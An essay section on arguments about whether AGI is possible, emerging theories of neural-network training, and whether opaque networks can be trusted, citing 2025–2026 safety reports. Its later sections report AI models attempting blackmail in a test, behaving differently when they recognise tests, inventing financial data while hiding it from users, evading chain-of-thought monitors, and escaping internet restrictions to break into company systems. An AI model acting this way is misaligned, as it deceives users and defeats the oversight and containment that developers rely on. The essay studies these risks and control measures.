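The claim that AGI is mathematically impossible also starts from complexity. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, distinguish "logic systems" from complex ones. A working car is a logic system because a fixed list of variables describes it, its behaviour settles into stable statistical patterns, and its parts work the same way on any suitable road.

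A complex system has none of these properties. New variables can appear, as when a child learns to swim. Nobody can derive a law from watching children in a playground, because the patterns may change at any time. Animals also behave differently in new surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith argue that today's mathematics can precisely model only logic systems, whereas an intelligent machine would have to cope with many complex systems. They think this rules out even a machine as clever as an ant.

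Their 2023 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, applies the argument to the brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply by a computer scientist at their own university, sets out its main steps:

1. The brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
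4. Nobody can model a complex system in that way.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Rapaport finds two claims in the fourth step. The first, which he calls the Epistemic Cannot, is that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems. The second, the Logical Cannot, is that no way to model them could exist. The conclusion depends on the second claim, but he thinks Landgrebe and Smith have evidence only for the first. Establishing a logical impossibility requires a proof, like Turing's about the limits of predicting programs. Landgrebe and Smith instead appeal to physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus. He also quotes the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, which rejects the idea that such systems are incomprehensible.

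Rapaport also disputes the second step. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same results by any means, from emulating it, which means going through the same steps. AGI needs only results within the human range, which includes many mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks the test is whether they have fewer serious accidents than people do. He adds that people manage with incomplete models of the world and even need them, because anyone who tried to take in everything would be too overwhelmed to act. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to claiming that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

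This is a good reply to a claim of impossibility, though it gives no reason to expect AGI. Rapaport himself doubts neural networks can reach AGI alone. He thinks language models lack real memory, reasoning and planning, and he would combine them with symbolic programs.

### Does training require a model of the brain?

Someone who trains a language model chooses an architecture, a loss and a rule for changing the weights. None of these describes a brain, so the second step of the argument seems not to apply. The builder needs a way to measure success, which training uses to adjust the weights.

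Landgrebe and Smith had already answered this in 2021. They regard training as a form of modelling, since the network becomes an implicit model of whatever produced its data. People are complex systems, so no collection of recorded conversations is representative of the next conversation. A network that learns from such recordings will therefore fail sooner or later, in ways that no human speaker would. This argument doesn't depend on the brain, only on the world continuing to produce situations unlike the training data.

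That is a real weakness of trained networks, and it explains many of their mistakes. But it does not show how often a network will fail, and the 2021 paper's examples have held up poorly. The paper claimed that machines cannot learn to conduct real conversations and that networks do not generalise. By 2024 Rapaport, who denies that ChatGPT understands anything, conceded that its replies are arguably appropriate to a conversation as a whole. The paper also gave the traffic of downtown San Francisco as an example of an environment too complex for a self-driving car. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers there, although only in an area their makers know well.

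Evolution is also a problem for the argument, because it produced human intelligence without a plan. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but object that people cannot repeat the process, because nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive or imitate the pressures that shaped our ancestors. Gradient descent needs only a score to improve, not a survival drive or those pressures. Whether any score that people can write down leads to general intelligence is a question for experiment.

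### A physics of training

Simon and colleagues agree that training is complex, but they expect to find regularities in it. They hope for a theory of training, called learning mechanics, that would predict averages and totals without predicting most individual weights, much as the physics of gases describes a gas without tracking each molecule. They offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

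The first is that some simplified networks have exact solutions. Take a chain of two weights, u and v, with no bend in the activation function. The input is 1, the right answer is s, and the loss is (uv − s)². The correction to u depends on v and the correction to v depends on u, so this is feedback in Stein and Raidl's sense. If both weights start out equal and the steps are small, the output p = uv nevertheless follows a formula:

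p(t) = s / (1 + (s/p₀ − 1)e^(−4st))

Here p₀ is the starting output and t is the number of steps times the learning rate. With s = 1, a starting output of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.01, the output is only 0.09 after 57 steps. It reaches 0.5 after about 115 steps and 0.99 after about 230, so learning appears to stall before it improves rapidly. If s is 0.25, the output takes about 318 steps to reach half of s. Andrew Saxe and colleagues found the same behaviour in larger networks of this type in 2014. Such networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

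Theorists also study networks with infinitely many units in each layer, where they can ignore individual units. The hidden activity in these networks either hardly changes during training or adapts to the data, depending on how small the last layer's starting weights are. This work helped produce a method for finding a good learning rate on a small network and, with the right scaling rules, reusing it on a much larger one. The method answers part of Stein and Raidl's complaint that such settings are guesswork.

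Quite different networks can learn much the same thing, which is another sign of regularity. Several image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Finally, researchers have found simple laws by measurement, such as the scaling laws.

A law about the steepness of the loss has gone further, because researchers can largely explain it. Imagine the loss as a valley, with the weights somewhere on its side. Let w be the distance from the bottom in one direction and let the loss be ½cw², where c measures how sharply the valley curves. The slope is cw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

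w(next) = (1 − ηc)w

If η is 0.1 and c is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and the weights settle at the bottom. If c is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, and the weights bounce from side to side, farther each time. The threshold between the two behaviors is c = 2/η, which here is 20.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three network architectures, using all the training examples at every step, and tracked the sharpness, which is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. The sharpness rose gradually to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then stayed near that value while the loss kept falling, although by the simple formula training should have diverged. When the researchers changed the learning rate, the level at which the sharpness settled changed too.

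The reason is that the curvature of a real network's loss depends on other weights. Suppose training can also change c. The slope of ½cw² with respect to c is ½w², so gradient descent lowers c whenever w bounces, and faster when the bounces are larger. With a learning rate of 0.1, a bounce of 0.1 lowers c by 0.0005 per step, and a bounce of 1 lowers it by 0.05. Once c falls below 2/η, the bouncing dies away, the sharpness starts to rise again, and the cycle repeats. Alex Damian and colleagues worked this out for more realistic cases in 2022, and later calculations based on similar ideas closely match the paths weights take in training.

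Here feedback keeps sharpness, an important quantity, at a level that anyone can calculate from the learning rate, although Stein and Raidl treat feedback as an obstacle to understanding. The explanation is incomplete because nobody can yet explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

Simon and colleagues also answer objections that the project is hopeless, including the objection that competent researchers have looked for a theory for decades and would have found one by now. They reply that networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are easy to run and precise, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. This reply would be weak by itself, since Loosemore had warned that researchers would always blame slow progress on not having done enough work. The sharpness result strengthens it, because that work involved numerical predictions that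 could have failed. Simon and colleagues also name ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within the next decade, including how to calculate scaling exponents in advance, so their optimism can be tested too.

A second objection is that theorists understand only networks far simpler than a language model. Simon and colleagues accept that explaining a language model will take a long time, but they point out that partial theories are already useful, for example in carrying over learning rates from small networks to large ones. They answer people who care only about what a model does by saying that networks can be studied at several levels, like those of physics, biology and psychology. They compare their own theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

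Simon and colleagues accept that their theory of sharpness and average loss will be too low-level by itself to settle questions of meaning, such as whether some feature in a network stands for Texas. If it succeeds, it will reduce learning opacity much more directly than prediction opacity.

### Fire and its embers

*Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* addresses intelligence itself, whether in brains or machines. It gives four reasons to think that people can understand it in principle.

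Claims that something can never be understood have often been wrong. In 1903, for example, the physicist Lord Kelvin still thought that biology needed a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. This is a fair reason not to give up early, but some limits are permanent. Mathematicians have proved that some questions have no general method of solution, though nobody has a comparable proof about intelligence.

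The next reason is that intelligence shows regularities. People with roughly the same genes made stone axes and designed nuclear reactors, without evolving a new brain area for each invention, so something general must be at work. But this might be a general way of learning, in which case people could understand how a mind learns and still be unable to summarise everything it has learned.

The third concerns the gap between what scientists know about single neurons and what everyone knows about people. A mother can predict her child's behaviour better than any formal model of the brain can, so there must be some structure that nobody has yet put into words. Some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, each time a nurse comes in, even though the details of their brain activity must differ from day to day. This is evidence against inferring chaos too quickly from sensitivity,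 since at least some of what a brain does is stable under small disturbances.

The last reason is that researchers have already made progress, for example on how to weigh a theory's simplicity against its fit with the evidence. One answer, minimum message length, is to choose the theory that gives the shortest total description of the theory and the data together. If a coin is assumed to be fair, recording 100 tosses takes 100 binary digits. If 90 of the tosses are heads, stating that number takes about 7 digits and recording the tosses then takes only about 47, for a total of 54, so the method chooses the theory that the coin is biased. If 52 are heads, stating the number still takes 7 digits but saves almost nothing on the tosses, so the method chooses the theory that the coin is fair. This is knowledge about good reasoning, but it doesn't explain how a brain or a trained network reasons,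 because no computer can carry out the ideal version of the method, which considers every possible program as a theory.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* concedes that a language model like ChatGPT may have no complete and short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could occur in a thousand different places. Von Neumann conjectured something similar about the visual brain in 1948. On this view, intelligence in general is understandable, even if a particular mind is too messy to describe both briefly and completely.

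A burning log shows that people can understand a process without being able to predict its details. No two logs burn alike, and scientists may never be able to say which splinter will become the first ember to drift west, but they know what fire is, why it happens, and how to start it and put it out.

The population formula illustrates the same distinction. Someone who knows the starting population only to two decimal places cannot predict the tenth generation. But from almost any start, the population spends half its time below 0.5 and about 20 per cent below 0.1. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that finding the right level of detail may be a promising way to make training easier to understand, so they are closer to Simon and colleagues than the phrase "pipe dream" implies.

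How much the missing detail matters depends on the question. Researchers can predict whether larger networks will have a lower loss without it, but they may need it to predict whether a particular model will attempt blackmail when given a particular set of emails.

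## From doubting that networks will work to doubting that they can be trusted, 2023–2026

In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that people who build an AI without understanding it have no basis for predicting a good outcome, but no network could then do enough for the warning to matter in practice. While networks only labelled photographs or played Go, nobody needed to predict how one would respond to a particular set of emails. By 2026 companies were letting networks write programs, operate computers and work for hours without supervision. Their success had removed much of the doubt that networks would work, but it made the doubt that they could be trusted more pressing, because a capable system can do more damage than a weak one.

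The newer form of the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cover only some of the situations in which people will use a system.
2. Nobody can read the system's aims from its weights.
3. Therefore good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

An aim here is an outcome that a system's actions tend to bring about in many situations, whether or not the system has feelings about it.

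The conclusion follows only if we have some reason to think the system may behave differently outside the tests. A restaurant inspector can't watch every meal but still learns a lot about a kitchen from a surprise visit, and less from one the cooks expect. Language models also sometimes recognise a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, attempted blackmail in the email scenario only after researchers had removed the directions for words such as "fake".

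Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a system has a harmful aim, and that a harmless system would pass the tests 99 per cent of the time. If a harmful system would pass only 10 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimate to about 1 per cent. If a harmful system would pass 90 per cent of the time because it can tell a test from real use, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9 per cent.

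### Systems that people grow

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a widely read version of this argument, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He borrowed Chris Olah's remark that people grow these systems more than they build them. A developer chooses the architecture, the data and the training method, and the mechanisms inside the model develop from these, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the light but not the position of each leaf. A character in a video game says a line because somebody programmed it to, but nobody can say exactly why a language model makes a mistake in summarising a financial document.

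According to Amodei, developers struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. Watching what a model does is an especially unreliable way to detect deception, and he compared it to asking people whether they are terrorists.

He also saw that opacity makes it hard to show that the danger is real, since nobody can observe a model planning to deceive. In 2025 he knew of experiments in which models lied after somewhat artificial training, but knew of no solid evidence that any model had deceived people to gain power in real use. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments compelling and those who found them laughable.

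Amodei had no doubt that networks would work. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he considered it unacceptable to know nothing about how such systems work. He hoped for a reliable scan of a model, like a medical MRI, within five to ten years. His researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case they had found about 3 per cent or less.

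In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue that companies grow AI systems. The book's online supplement, *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, calls it an extremely bad idea to scale something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Amodei wants interpretability to catch up while companies keep building, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want companies to stop first. They think a science of intelligence matters mainly for what people do after that.

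The supplement also gives a good example of what understanding adds to a record of success. Someone who knows how the gears in a car's differential fit together can predict how they will turn, and also when that prediction will fail, such as when the teeth have worn down and slip. A driver who knows only that the car has worked for ten years can predict that it will work tomorrow, but doesn't know what would make it stop.

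Calling a neural network "grown" describes how people make it and does not by itself show that it is dangerous. People have eaten wheat for thousands of years without having designed it. But selection can also produce traits that breeders did not want. In the 1960s American breeders released the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps, and withdrew it a few years later because it contained too much of a natural poison. Chemists could measure the poison once somebody thought to look for it, but nobody has a comparable way to measure a harmful aim in a neural network.

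Amodei also overstates the contrast with ordinary software, since programmers do not intend their bugs. But a programmer who finds a bug can usually trace it to particular lines, fix them and explain why the fix works.

### Written reasoning as a window

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and developers hoped that people, or other models acting as monitors, could read it and notice problems early. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

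We can expect the text to be informative because of how a transformer computes. A transformer with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 successive steps before it has to write the next token, if each layer counts as one step. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, much as a person doing long division has to use paper. The text should therefore reveal the most about plans that take a lot of reasoning, and the least about simple acts that need no notes.

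In one case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, a model left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. Investigators could recognize the problem without interpreting the model's weights.

However, a model's written reasoning may omit things that affect its answer or describe its method incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers described carrying the one, although it had used another method. If trainers penalise suspicious sentences, gradient descent can remove the sentences while the behaviour continues. Amodei has a similar concern about interpretability tools. He wants developers to treat them like a hidden exam and rarely use the results to adjust training, because a model might otherwise learn to pass the exam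 without becoming safer. In 2025, according to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor models.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that monitorability was lower than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra included less incriminating information in its reasoning and escaped the monitors in some tests, though OpenAI said that evaluators had told the model to avoid detection in most of these. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text and thought the problem might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits the mechanical explanation.

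The same document describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Flag counts are harder to interpret when monitorability falls. Suppose monitors used to catch 80 of every 100 harmful acts and now raise 40 flags. There may have been 50 harmful acts, with monitors still catching 80% of them, or 100, with monitors catching only 40%. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, but because flag counts alone can't distinguish the two, a company would want evidence that does not depend on the model's written reasoning.

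A change of architecture could make models' reasoning even harder to follow. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which sends its activity through the same layers several times before writing a token. With four passes, 100 layers could perform about 400 successive steps without writing them out. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed less by the effect on Astra than by the possibility that other companies might take the idea further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman said reading written reasoning may work less well as models compute more without writing it out.

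By 30 November, OpenAI was treating this as a general trend, stating in *People must remain in control of the future* that models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, the first based on monitorability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of this kind eight days earlier.

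OpenAI would define the thresholds by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a loss of 2.30 has a perplexity of about 10, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity is easy to measure, but companies would have to agree on a common text and how to divide it into tokens. It is also a rough guide to danger, because a model can gain a new ability with little change in its average loss.

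### An attack and a call for safety cases

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The testing programme was meant to contain the models, so the testers had failed to foresee what it would allow. In August, OpenAI still had a significant number of projects on hold until it could move them to more secure systems.

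The incident shows that an untrustworthy system can already cause harm. It is weaker evidence that opacity caused the harm, because better isolation might have prevented the attack even if no one understood the models. OpenAI has since decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and has its strongest models try to break out so that engineers can find gaps in the isolation.

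On 28 September, OpenAI called in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

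Opacity matters in the step from evidence to claim. To show that a model in training cannot reach the internet, developers might point out that engineers have cut the connection and that repeated attempts to get out have failed. This argument works almost equally well for a model that nobody understands. But developers who claim that the model will not sabotage a customer's files rely on tests and monitoring, and they have to explain why behaviour in the tests should carry over to the customer's office.

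OpenAI relies more on isolating the model during training and more on the model's good behaviour once people are using it. Opacity therefore weakens the safety case most when the model becomes useful. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

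### Trusting things that nobody understands

Amodei exaggerated when he called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. People also trust surgeons and pilots without being able to read their brains, so trust does not require understanding the mechanism.

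Use and trials showed that aspirin could be trusted, and they can do the same for networks for many purposes. But a language model, unlike a pill, may detect signs of a test and behave differently. People can recognise tests too, so employers also check references, require two signatures for large payments and limit a new employee's powers at first.

Similar precautions can make networks safer, but they may work less well when a company runs thousands of copies of one model. A surgeon may notice a mistake made by another surgeon who trained separately. Two copies of a network with the same weights and the same information are likely to make the same mistake, so having one approve the other's work adds little. A different model would be a better check if it does not share the same weakness.

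### How far testing can go

Some people think that enough testing can justify trusting a network even if no one can read its weights, and there is evidence for this. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had built tests from real incidents, and that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. For example, it found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks. It trained a model to remember them, without having to find the circuit responsible, and the model stayed within its limits for longer.

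Testing works when a failure is common enough to show up and somebody recognises it. If a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, the probability that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails one task in 10,000 therefore has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 30,000 tests, so 30,000 tests without a failure are good evidence that the rate is lower than that. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a service that handles ten million tasks a day would still fail on a thousand of them.

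That may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for attacks on other companies' computers. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real tasks, which is the point in dispute. Monitoring real use helps because nobody has to imagine every situation beforehand, but the first serious failure may then happen to a customer. Disclosed incidents do not show how often models misbehave either. OpenAI warned that the six cases it published in September were individual instances and not a measure of frequency, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

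Testing is therefore most convincing where failures are frequent, visible and minor. For rare, serious failures, a developer needs some other reason to expect good behaviour, such as an understanding of the mechanism or a barrier that works whatever the model does.

### Would another kind of system be easier to read?

Since 2023 some defenders of neural networks have argued that networks, though opaque, may be easier to read than anything else of equal power. They point out that every intelligent animal has a brain made of many simple connected cells, and that networks quickly overtook decades of hand-written programs for vision, speech and translation. They suggest that general intelligence may require this sort of structure, in which case a digital network is the most convenient version to study. Its units work in step, while brain cells fire at irregular times. Anyone with access can also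 read, copy or change every weight in a network, whereas nobody can read the strength of every connection in a living brain.

The comparison with brains is fair, but brains set a low standard. Evolution is also a poor guide to what intelligence requires. It works by small, unplanned changes, so it would favour parts that can improve that way even if a planned design would do better. For example, animals evolved legs, though wheels are more efficient on a road. A computer is also made of simple connected units, its transistors, yet people can read the programs they run on it.

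The same defenders say the difficulty comes mainly from the subject matter. A model that predicts all kinds of text has to represent most of what people write about, and any system that did this equally well would be hard to interpret. Others expect any form of representation, however logical it looks, to become opaque once it captures enough of the world's detail.

Changing a network's form does not guarantee that people can read it. A network of ReLU units can be rewritten as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. But each unit can be on or off, so a network with only 100 units may have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. A tree of that size would be too large for anyone to read, even though each question in it would be clear.

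Yet a network's form does affect how easily people can understand it. OpenAI trained small models with very few connections, and these did the same tasks with circuits that a person could draw. Superposition also makes networks harder to understand, and it does not come directly from the subject matter. The subject does set a minimum complexity, but ordinary training seems to produce networks more complex than that. Looped transformers show that designers can also move further from the minimum. If today's networks are among the more readable options, their successors may well be harder to understand.

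This reply also conflates length with opacity. No one can read everything in a large library, but a visitor can find a book, correct an error in it and know that the other books have not changed. A trained network offers no such assurance, because one weight may contribute to thousands of unrelated answers. Safety requires reliable answers to particular questions, such as whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, but it may not require understanding everything the system contains.

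A system's aims might also be much simpler than its knowledge. In a chess program, the rule that checkmate wins takes one line, while the knowledge of which positions are promising may take millions of weights. A designer could try to keep the part that chooses between outcomes small and separate, and leave the rest opaque. But most aims people care about depend on the opaque part. A rule against deceiving the user is easy to write down, but its effect depends on what the system classifies as deception, which is part of its opaque knowledge.

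### What a readable alternative would have to show

An alternative would first have to match a good network on the same tasks at a price somebody would pay. Rudin's interpretable models do this for tables of facts about people, but that is little evidence that they could do so for language or vision. The alternative would also have to stay readable as it grew, since many approaches look clear when they handle only fifty concepts. And the system would have to run on the readable description itself, not on something else that is explained afterwards.

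A practical test could build on an exercise that Amodei describes. One team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Researchers could plant the same flaws in a network and in its proposed replacement and give investigators equal time with each. Some systems should have no planted flaw, so that false alarms count against a method, and some flaws should be of a kind the investigators have never seen. The replacement would count as more readable if investigators found more of its flaws, raised fewer false alarms and could predict what each repair would change. The test should also include neural networks with few connections, since one of these may turn out to be the best readable alternative.
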